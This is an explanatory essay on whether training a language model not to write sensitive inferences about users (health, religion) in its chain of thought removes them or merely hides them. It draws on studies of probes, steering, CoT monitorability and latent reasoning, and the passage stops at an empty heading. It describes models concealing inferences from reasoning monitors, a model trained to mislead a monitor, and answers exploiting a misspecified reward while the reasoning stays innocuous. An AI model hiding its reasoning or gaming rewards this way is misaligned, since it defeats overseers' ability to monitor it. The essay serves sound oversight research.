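# Does training AI models not to state sensitive inferences about users remove the inferences or hide them?

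## The training practice and the four things it could do

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can work out things its users never told it from cues such as word choice, place names, meal times and medicines. A *sensitive inference* is a conclusion about someone's health, religion, sexual orientation or similar trait that a model draws from such cues rather than from a statement by the user. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and sensitive inferences can appear there. A developer can train the model to stop writing them. The model may then stop drawing the inference, or it may keep drawing it and acting on it without any sign of this in the text. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this for health, religion or orientation, so an answer has to rely on related experiments.

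Language models have been able to infer personal attributes from text since at least 2023. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and marital status. The highest accuracy was about 85% for the first guess and 95% for the first three. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne based on a complaint about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. The study did not test for health, religion or orientation, and it instructed the models to profile the writer, which a chatbot answering an ordinary request is not told to do. Later work has found that models hold some internal picture of the user, called a *user model*, even without such instructions.

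### A meal plan

Suppose a user asks for a week-long meal plan. The first meal each day must be before dawn, with nothing more until sunset, and each meal needs a carbohydrate count to match to an insulin dose. The user doesn't explain the hours or name an illness.

The user probably has diabetes and is probably a Muslim fasting for Ramadan. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health and religion. But a dietitian could be writing for a patient, or a daughter for her father, and Bahá'ís also fast during daylight hours.

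A model could *state* the inference by opening with a remark about fasting in Ramadan with diabetes, perhaps adding that Islam exempts people whom the fast would harm. It could *use it silently* by leaving out pork and wine and starting each sunset meal with dates, as is customary, without giving a reason. Or it could *ignore* the inference and fill the permitted hours with the same dishes anyone else would get, such as a bacon omelette at four in the morning. Ignoring the inference is not obviously the best option. A tactful human cook would probably use it silently or just ask.

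Religion is the better test of the two attributes. The user mentioned insulin, and any competent plan has to account for it because fasting on insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. An answer shaped by an inference of diabetes therefore looks much like one shaped by the user's own words. But nothing in the request rules out pork, so if the plans repeatedly leave it out, something beyond the literal request caused the omission.

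### Where an inference can sit

A reasoning model writes a *chain of thought*, text in which it works through the task before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, the safety document for that model, describes how such models learn through training to refine this process, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. For the meal plan, the chain of thought might include a line such as "before dawn and after sunset, so probably Ramadan; avoid pork". To *verbalize* an inference is to write it down, in either the chain of thought or the answer.

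Developers value this text because it reveals a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. Monitoring the reasoning depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which the stated reasoning reports what determined the answer. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it attributes the missing pork to carbohydrate counts when the model left it out because of the user's likely religion.

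A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while it processes words. People can't interpret them by reading them, but researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a user attribute from the activations, using conversations where the attribute is already known. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use *steering*, which means changing the activations during a run, for instance away from the pattern that goes with "Muslim user", and checking whether the output changes too.

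Staab and colleagues' formal description of a malicious chatbot already covers part of this. Each round of conversation has a user message, a hidden response that only the operator can read, and a public response. A chain of thought that the developer keeps from users corresponds to the hidden response. The model's activations are even less accessible, because reading them requires special tools.

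In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. A *reasoning penalty* lowers the reward when the chain of thought contains some unwanted kind of content. In its simplest form, with $c$ for the chain of thought and $a$ for the answer,

$$R(c,a) = Q(a) - \lambda D(c)$$

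where $Q$ scores the answer, $D$ is 1 if a detector finds a sensitive inference in the reasoning and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a meal plan worth 0.9 earns 0.4 if the reasoning mentions Ramadan and the full 0.9 if it does not. The activations appear nowhere in the formula.

### What Google and OpenAI say they do

Both companies have made public statements about sensitive traits. Some govern the answers users receive, and others govern the notes a product keeps between conversations. These rules do not by themselves cover the model's reasoning.

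In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets its assistant Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, by Google vice president Woodward (2026), says that Gemini tries to avoid "making proactive assumptions" on sensitive matters such as health, but will discuss them when the user asks. Google's longer account, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), gives the same rule in nearly the same words. "Making" an assumption could mean forming it or voicing it. The offer to discuss these matters on request suggests voicing, but neither author settles the point or explains how Google trains for it. Venkatachary lists "inferences used to help answer your prompts" among the material Google trains on, so the system does draw inferences of some kind when answering, but the account doesn't say whether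 they include sensitive ones.

Woodward also tells users how to correct a wrong guess. Gemini might assume from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a father loves golf, when he is only there for his son. He can then tell Gemini the real reason. This works when the user can see the guess, but a dietitian whose meal plan leaves out pork because of an unstated guess may never notice that there is anything to correct.

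The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this version has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the central rule, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The rule therefore covers using context as well as mentioning it. According to KIberblick, the model should also keep what the user said separate from what it concluded, and give full and correct answers about how it used context. In sensitive cases, it should disclose an assumption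 or ask rather than decide silently. For the meal plan, that would seem to mean asking about Ramadan before dropping the pork.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same pages rather differently in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), summing up the advice as integrating the information "silently or naturally" when possible. The two readings are compatible if silence is for ordinary context and disclosure is for sensitive context. But then a model has to recognize that a request is sensitive before it can follow the right instruction, and it can't recognize that the meal plan touches on religion without having already made the inference. An instruction to handle sensitive inferences with care therefore more or less assumes that the model makes them.

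The Spec also leaves the training method open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI concedes there that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. One reason OpenAI gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

OpenAI's promise about stored memory is older and has become less clear. Its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asks. In September 2026, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the help page for a year-end feature, still included a version of this promise, stating that OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember such details proactively. By late October, the main help page,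 *Memory in ChatGPT*, no longer included it and stated that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT".

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a background process that builds memories from past chats without waiting for a request. OpenAI tests whether the system's answers use those memories correctly. For example, a user who once mentioned being vegetarian should get vegetarian suggestions when asking about meal prep. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memory entries donated by 766 users. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them. Most were mundane, but 23 held medical records, some with drug names and doses. A language model labelled the entries, so the counts are approximate. The medical entries that Garimella spot-checked were things users had disclosed,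 so the study provides little evidence about what ChatGPT infers.

Remembered health data can help people. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) described a traveller whose nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results the traveller had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

One control on OpenAI's memory page raises nearly the same problem as training. A user can select "Don't mention this again" for a remembered fact, which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source.

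Neither Google nor OpenAI says in any of these documents that it penalizes sensitive inferences in the chain of thought. As a general policy, OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought at all during reinforcement learning, because it wants them to stay informative. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, by the same group, warns that this ability may be fragile under different training procedures. A developer could still adopt a penalty on sensitive inferences in reasoning, because companies log reasoning and sometimes show it to users, and a line identifying someone as a diabetic Muslim is awkward in either place.

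### Four outcomes

Suppose a developer applies the penalty and, by the developer's own measure, it works. The chain of thought for the meal plan now covers the hours and the carbohydrates and doesn't mention religion. The developer still doesn't know whether the model's activations still represent the user's religion, or whether that religion still affects the plan.

| | Affects the answer | Does not affect the answer |
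|---|---|---|
| **Attribute represented** | Concealment | Disuse |
| **Attribute not represented** | Proxy effect | Removal |

The model's reasoning could read the same in all four cells, so telling them apart takes other evidence. Probes and steering supply some of it, and a comparison request supplies the rest. The comparison request keeps the same hours and insulin, but the user explains that a study of meal timing sets the schedule. Because a model's output varies from run to run, a researcher would send each request many times and count how often each dish appears.

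**Removal** is presumably the outcome a privacy advocate would hope for. A probe for religion does no better than guessing, and the two users get the same range of meal plans, including some with bacon omelettes. The drawback is that the fasting user now has to mention not eating pork.

With **disuse**, the probe detects the user's religion about as accurately as before training, but the plans for the two users do not differ, and steering toward or away from "Muslim user" does not change the menu. The model still has the information but does not use it here, though it might for a different request or after further training.

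In **concealment**, the model uses the inference without stating it. The probe succeeds, the fasting user's meal plans drop pork and add dates, and steering the model away from "Muslim user" brings the pork back, but the chain of thought discusses carbohydrates or explains the dates as a quick source of sugar. This is harmless in a meal plan, and perhaps even considerate, but it would be much less so if the same hidden step changed what a model told someone about a job application or a loan.

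In a **proxy effect**, the probe finds nothing and steering has nothing to act on, but the two users' plans still differ. The model might have learned from recipe sites to associate meals before dawn with dates and lentil soup, without ever inferring that the user is Muslim. Lenders that never record race can produce the same pattern by using postcodes. The result for the user is much the same as under concealment, and researchers have trouble telling the two apart because a probe can also find nothing when it is too weak or trained on the wrong part of the network. The menus are firmer evidence in that situation. If pork keeps disappearing from one user's plan but not the other's, something tied to religion is still affecting the answer.

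## Why penalizing words need not remove an inference

The argument that a model may go on making and using an inference despite a reasoning penalty has four premises:

1. The user's messages contain information about the attribute.
2. Using that information raises the task score.
3. The penalty depends only on the text of the reasoning.
4. The model can use the attribute without writing about it.

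If all four premises hold, a model that makes the inference without stating it scores higher than one that neither makes nor states it. But each premise can fail, and the argument is much stronger for some inferences than for others.

### How little an inference can take

Staab and colleagues profiled Reddit users with large language models, but *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that relatively simple models can also infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. It suggests that word choice, tone and patterns of reasoning reveal these traits. Users can't easily prevent these inferences. Some browser extensions flag names and places before a user sends a message, but *Beyond PII* (2025) found such tools not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark that identifies a city.

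Some messages reveal almost nothing about the user. If someone asks for 40 miles in kilometres, a model's only basis for guessing whether they have diabetes is how common diabetes is among users, so there is no inference about that person for a penalty to remove.

When there are cues, combining them can take very little computation. Suppose one user in ten has diabetes. A user who never mentions insulin asks for the carbohydrates in each meal, which (to make up some numbers) people with diabetes do six times as often as other people. The user also wants a sugary snack to keep in a gym bag, which people with diabetes ask for five times as often. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by these two *likelihood ratios*:

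$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 6\times 5=\frac{10}{3},\qquad P(\text{diabetes}\mid\text{cues})=\frac{10/3}{1+10/3}\approx 0.77$$

Two cues raise the probability from 10% to about 77%. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the odds becomes addition: −2.20 + 1.79 + 1.61 = 1.20. Adding weighted inputs is one of the most basic operations in a neural network, and it doesn't require the model to write anything.

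The calculation assumes that the cues are independent once you know whether the user has diabetes. Endurance runners break that assumption because they also count carbohydrates and carry sugar. If the snack added no information beyond the first request, the probability would be only 40%.

### When silent use wins

The reward is again $R = Q - \lambda D$, but the penalty for a mention, $\lambda$, is now 0.30. The task scores below are invented.

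| What the model does | Task score | Reward | Reward if silent use scores only 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the inference and uses it | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uses it silently | 0.78 | **0.78** | 0.69 |
| Drops it | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |

Before the penalty, silent use scores slightly lower than stated use because notes help the model keep track. But silent use avoids the penalty, so it scores highest by a wide margin. In the last column, the model performs badly without notes. For example, it might take the bacon out of the meal plan without recounting the carbohydrates. Dropping the inference then scores highest, but by only 0.01.

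The size of the penalty doesn't affect the choice between silent use and no use. In the first case, any $\lambda$ above 0.02 makes silent use better than stated use, but the gap between silent use and no use is 0.08 whether $\lambda$ is 0.30 or 30. So a developer who finds the inference still affecting answers can't fix that by increasing the penalty.

Actual training compares sampled responses with one another. The method that Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use is typical. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and gives each an *advantage*, its reward minus the group average:

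$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} R_j$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that six of eight meal plans state the inference, one uses it silently and one ignores it. The average reward is 0.56, so the advantages are −0.06, +0.22 and +0.14 respectively, and training at first encourages both silent use and ignoring the inference. Once no plans state the inference and the group is evenly split between the other two kinds, silent use has an advantage of +0.04 and ignoring the inference has −0.04. Noise in the grader's scores could easily outweigh that difference.

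Training can also only reinforce what the model tries. If seven sampled plans state the inference and one ignores it, ignoring it gets +0.175 and using it silently gets nothing, because no plan did that. The model could therefore learn to drop the inference even though using it silently would have scored higher. However, models do seem to find silent strategies. When Yan and Hewitt rewarded the wrong behaviour without penalizing the reasoning, the answers exploited the reward while the reasoning was still mostly about the stated task.

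The table's result depends mostly on the assumption that tailored plans score 0.08 higher. Whether they do depends on the grader. One that checks only the carbohydrate counts would give a plan with bacon the same score as a plan without it. Wrong guesses also lower the score. At 77%, the odds of being right are about 10 to 3, so acting on the guess raises the average score only if a wrong guess lowers it by less than about 3.3 times the amount a right guess adds.

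A model may use an attribute even when doing so does not increase its reward. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models applied different standards of care to patients of different ethnicities with the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants. These answers do not seem better than unbiased ones, but if both receive the same reward, training on that reward does not discourage the bias.

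### What the penalty changes besides the text

The penalty is calculated only from text, but training with it changes the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that produce its activations, reasoning and answers. In Yan and Hewitt's method, each response's advantage applies to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the response, including the answer. So when a plan mentions Ramadan and leaves out pork, training makes the mention less likely, and also the pork-free menu, at least when it follows similar reasoning.

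This spillover is probably the best reason to think a penalty might remove more than words. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports spillover in the other direction, where training on outputs alone can change the reasoning. The formula doesn't determine how much a penalty on reasoning weakens the inference itself, so that has to be measured in experiments.

### Inferences that need written steps

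Suppose a user uploads three years of meal logs. The logs show no lunches for about a month each year, and that month starts about eleven days earlier each time. To infer Ramadan from this, a model has to find the gap in each year, compare the dates and connect the shift with the Islamic lunar calendar. Some steps depend on the results of others, so a model that can't write them down may not complete them.

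The reason lies in the *transformer*, the design behind most language models. A transformer produces each token with one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Within a pass, it can do many steps in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. To compute further, it has to write a token and read it back.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step such as written text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds range from 4,490 simple operations in sequence for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Adding up two cues would take very few of these operations.

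*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on accuracy that hold however developers train the model. It defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. A model can't exceed this ceiling when filler replaces its chain of thought. In one test, small models multiplied long sequences of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members. They were always right with their chain of thought, but with filler they were right about one time in 60, no better than guessing. On mathematics benchmarks, filler lowered larger models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points.

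He and colleagues, by contrast, expect classification to have a ceiling of one, so erasing the chain would not hurt performance. Guessing diabetes from two cues is classification. The meal logs are harder to categorize, because the theorems concern inputs that keep getting longer and don't show what a particular model can do with three years of dates.

Tests of unwritten reasoning give a rough idea of how much a model can infer without writing out its steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models to answer chained questions immediately, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. When it only had to recall two numbers and add them, Gemini 3 Pro was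 right 89% of the time. Combining cues about a user is more like this addition task. Greenblatt warns of a small chance that Gemini wrote out hidden reasoning before answering, which would inflate its scores.

Small models do much worse. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% on a two-step task without writing out the steps, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first. A penalty might therefore remove an inference from a small model but only stop a large one from stating it.

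A model can work through steps it doesn't write down, and researchers can sometimes decode those steps from its activations. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large open models meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, between a question and its answer. With the filler, one model's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. The researchers then decoded intermediate values from the activations with 82–94% accuracy, and swapping in activations from a different question changed many of the answers. An inference about someone's religion may be harder to decode, because these tasks have well-defined intermediate values.

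### Needing the text without mentioning the attribute

A task can require written reasoning even though the attribute never appears in it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models thyroid cases to diagnose, kept those that the model almost never got right without a chain of thought, and removed one fact about the patient at a time. They estimated the fact's influence from how often the diagnosis was correct with it ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$):

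$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

If a model diagnoses correctly 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it isn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. For one model, the measured share was at least 19%, yet sex almost never appeared as a factor in the chains of thought.

Bürger and colleagues also added the patient's sex only after the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't give sex as a reason. The model had read the patient's sex in the prompt and faced no penalty for mentioning it, so the result is about a model using information without saying so, not about inferring it.

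Bürger and colleagues suspect that an attribute will show up in the text once a model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, except when training puts direct pressure on the text, as a reasoning penalty does.

Even for the meal logs, then, a model that stops mentioning religion may still go through the same reasoning steps. A penalty on mentioning religion leaves the rest of the chain of thought in place. The model could work through the dates and call the result "the seasonal schedule", which a detector looking for religious terms would miss. The theorems of He and colleagues require the chain to have useful content, but not content that people can understand.

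Hiding steps can reduce accuracy, however. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for both solving equations and misleading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model left steps out of the text, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. If silent use of an inference reduced accuracy that much, it would rank well below no use in the reward table.

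New designs could make it easier for models to reason without writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that the depth available for unwritten reasoning has grown slowly in open models. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Models that pass activations forward instead of written tokens could increase this depth enormously. By design, the measure doesn't account for ordinary training, so it can show how much room a model has for silent inferences but not whether a penalty has led to any.

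### The older result from algorithmic fairness

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. An obvious way to stop a lending program from discriminating by religion is to leave religion out of its data, so that its decision is a function $f(x)$ of only the applicant's other features $x$. Leaving out a protected attribute in this way is called *fairness through unawareness*.

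Removing a sensitive attribute from the data fails when the other features still encode it. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the example that an algorithm can recover a person's gender from their name. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and notes that such encodings, including those of sexual preference, can go unrecognized and still have a discriminatory effect.

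*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) dismisses unawareness, which means withholding a sensitive attribute from a model, as ineffective because other data can predict the attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) still judges it generally insufficient. Some defend the approach in particular situations, and it works if nothing else in the data predicts the attribute.

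A reasoning penalty is weaker than unawareness, which at least removes the attribute from the input. The penalty leaves the meal hours in the request and only discourages the model from writing a note in its reasoning.

### Independence and mutual information

*Demographic parity*, a standard test in that literature, requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute. *Mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, is the number of bits by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. It is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are independent, so it measures departures from independence.

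Let $S$ be the user's religion, $X$ the messages, $Z$ the chain of thought and $O$ the answer. If the model's reasoning were the only route from the messages to the answer, then

$$I(S;O)\le I(S;Z)$$

and reasoning with no information about religion would guarantee an answer with none. But a transformer reads the messages again when it writes the answer. Anwar and colleagues draw this as $X\to Z$ and $(X,Z)\to O$, with a direct route from $X$ to $O$. The bound is then only $I(S;O)\le I(S;X)$, and the penalty doesn't change $X$. Suppose half of all users are Muslim, their requests make this certain, and the model leaves out pork for exactly those users while writing the same kind of carbohydrate arithmetic for everyone. The reasoning carries zero bits about religion and the menu carries one full bit, the maximum.

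Anwar and colleagues use mutual information to work out when reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. Let $Y$ be some property of the answer, such as whether the plan contains pork. The *uplift* $\delta$ is how much more accurately an ideal monitor predicts $Y$ from the prompt and the reasoning than from the prompt alone. They prove that

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

where the bar means "given the prompt". If the reasoning adds no information about pork, reading it can't help predict pork. It isn't enough for the reasoning to be informative about the answer in general, since page after page of carbohydrate arithmetic may predict the portion sizes perfectly and reveal nothing about the bacon.

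Their proposed remedy is to reward reasoning that stays informative. For each answer $o_i$ with reasoning $z_i$, training estimates

$$\hat I_i=\log \pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. The first term is high if the answer is likely after its own reasoning. The second is high if the answer is just as likely after the reasoning from all $K=16$ attempts at the same prompt. Anwar and colleagues scale the difference, cap it and add it to the task reward. In coding and mathematics tasks with exploitable flaws, this kept monitors largely accurate even when another part of the reward encouraged the model to fool them, though it helped less in a task that involved translating mathematics into formal code.

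The remedy does not always reward the model for stating a sensitive inference. If the model leaves out pork in every attempt, the omission is equally likely after all sixteen chains of thought, so the two terms cancel and mentioning Ramadan adds no reward. If it leaves out pork in only half its attempts, explaining the omission in those attempts does add reward, but then the developer rewards the same sentence that the reasoning penalty punishes.

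The estimate also relies on the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model can decode could score well. Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether their analysis extends to properties of the computation itself, such as whether a model has inferred someone's religion.

### What experiments should find

When an inference is easy to make and improves the answer, the argument predicts that training will hide it. The model should stop mentioning the attribute, but a probe should still detect it almost as well as before, and the answers should still depend on it. If training removed the inference instead, that would count against the argument and suggest that spillover through the weights is stronger than the reward formula implies.

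Changing the task score should affect whether a model silently uses an inference more than changing the penalty does. To test this, a researcher could train two copies of a model with the same penalty but different graders, one that gives tailored meal plans higher scores and one that gives them lower scores. The first copy should keep using the inference silently, while the second should come to use it less. If tailoring doesn't affect the score, the argument doesn't support a firm prediction, and the model may keep behaving as it did before.

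Penalizing words should more easily disrupt inferences that take many dependent steps, especially in small models. After the penalty, the model should either lose the inference, along with any accuracy that depended on it, or carry out the steps in more neutral words. A researcher could tell these outcomes apart by replacing the remaining reasoning with filler. If the model had been leaving pork off a user's menu and now includes it, it was probably using the neutral words to make the inference.

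## What probes find about users inside language models

Researchers can test whether a penalty hides an inference only if they can detect the inference in a model's activations. Several groups have trained probes for user attributes, mostly age, gender, education and income, and some are right more than 95% of the time. But a program that only counts words in the conversation can be about as accurate, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model has inferred anything about the user.

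### How a probe works

Every layer of a language model produces a list of activations for each token. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 5,120 entries. A *linear probe* multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot h}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and $\theta$ is the probe's weights. For a diabetes probe, training adjusts $\theta$ until $p$ is high for people with diabetes and low for everyone else. The researchers then score the probe on conversations they left out of this training.

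A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because if 60% of users are Christian, a probe that always predicts "Christian" is right 60% of the time. Many studies therefore report *macro F1*. The F1 score for a group combines the share of the probe's predictions of that group that are correct with the share of the group's members that the probe identifies. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight for each group, so a probe that ignores small groups scores badly.

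A probe can also be too powerful. A large enough classifier could compute the attribute itself from traces of the user's words, or memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed the *control task* in 2019 to check for this. Researchers assign each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. There is no reason for the model to represent random labels, so any success reflects the probe's capacity to memorize. A good probe does well on the real attribute and badly on the control task. Linear probes tend to pass because their capacity is limited, but passing doesn't show where the information came from.

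### High scores on invented users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display that shows people what a chatbot infers about them, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had no real conversations labelled with users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with invented users. The instructions for a male user included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

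The researchers trained two kinds of probe on Llama-2-Chat-13B. For the *reading probes*, they added the start of a chatbot sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. For the *control probes* (unrelated to control tasks), they took the activations at the end of the user's last message, without adding anything. The control probes are closer to ordinary use, because a typical request, such as one for a meal plan, doesn't include a prompt to guess the user's gender.

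In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the text of these conversations. It counts words, word pairs and fragments of two to four characters, and doesn't use a language model.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest category | Word and character counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
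| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the counts, and every control probe scores below them. On gender, the reading probe gets about ten more conversations right than the counts do, in a test set of 480. Counting only the user's own messages gave almost the same scores, so the clues were in what the invented users wrote. Some of those clues were not about the user. When Garg trained the counts on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender, which suggests that the counts had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style.

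Chen and colleagues noticed that probe accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, and took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy at the last token could rise even if the layers only carried words forward, because that token starts with no information about the earlier messages and gains it over successive layers.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. Suppose an invented user mentions her grandchildren. The model may have concluded that she is old, or its activations may just retain the word "grandchildren", and a probe for age would succeed either way. The conversations also made users' traits so easy to predict from the text alone that predictions from the model's activations had almost no room to do better.

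Garg measures that room with a *floor*, the score from simple features of the text, and a *ceiling*, the best score that the full input allows. The share of the room that a probe fills is

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Other published probes do well on the same test. One set, which predicts whether a statement is true, was trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while word counts scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Since the wording of the number comparisons didn't help with the translations, the activations must have contained something that both kinds of true statement share.

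A similar test could settle the question for religion. Researchers could train a probe on requests about fasting hours and food, then test it on requests about interest-free mortgages or which direction a hotel room faces. Both sets can point to a Muslim user but share few words. If a classifier based on word counts fails on the second set and the probe succeeds, the model connects the different cues. The users should be real people who report their religion separately, so that nobody has written the attribute into the conversation on purpose.

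### Decodable, represented and used

A probe's accuracy score shows only that an attribute is *decodable*, perhaps because the activations preserve the words "before dawn". An attribute is *represented* if the model has combined cues into something that stands for that attribute. The mortgage test is meant to check for this. An attribute is *used* if changing its representation changes the model's answer.

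Chen and colleagues used steering to test whether a chatbot uses the information about users that probes detect. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then added a probe's weights, multiplied by a constant, to the activations in ten layers. GPT-4 compared two answers produced under opposite settings and judged which suited, say, an older adult and which an adolescent. With the control probes, GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of questions. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers steered its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status.

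Only the activations changed, not the question, so word counts can't explain this. Llama-2-Chat evidently has activation directions that affect its answers roughly as a user model would. This partly answers Garg's objection, and Garg presents the floor as a complement to such interventions.

Steering doesn't fully settle the question. Pushing a model's activations strongly along a direction shows that the model can respond to it, but the activations may never move that far in ordinary conversations. The direction might also represent cheap travel in general rather than a conclusion about the person travelling. And how easily a probe can decode information is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. For gender, the control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes (0.91 against 0.94) but clearly better at steering (93% success against 80%).

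### Miso soup and K-pop

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. They built 14,000 conversations from templates for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The conversations covered age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. They trained probes only on the introductions, which either stated the attribute or gave no information about it. After the introduction, the simulated user spent six rounds talking about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some neutral and some stereotypically associated with a group.

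Stereotyped content strongly affected some probes. After conversations about topics such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. The figure for Llama 3.1 rose from zero to 24.6%.

Garg's objection is weaker here. A word counter trained on people saying that they are Asian would have learned nothing about miso soup, so the link between the two must come from the model. But the model might only associate the soup with Asia, without inferring anything about the user. The researchers also inserted the sentence "I think the race of this user is" before reading the activations, which could prompt a guess that the model would not otherwise make. The probes were also erratic, with Llama's and Gemma's age probes drifting towards "child" on neutral conversations.

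When a user asked "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from their own culture, the story had Korean street food and K-pop. Nobody had penalized these models for mentioning race in their reasoning. Ordinary safety training may have made them less likely to answer the direct question without stopping the association between interests and race from affecting the story.

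Steering had mixed results. When users stated their identity and then talked about interests associated with a different group, steering towards the stated identity made it the most likely group in more than 77% of conversations. For users who had not stated their identity, the researchers steered towards "no information". For some attributes, this lowered the model's next-word probabilities for the stereotyped group, but its answers to indirect questions generally mentioned that group even more often. A developer who checked only the probabilities would have thought the intervention was working.

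### What the model takes the user to be

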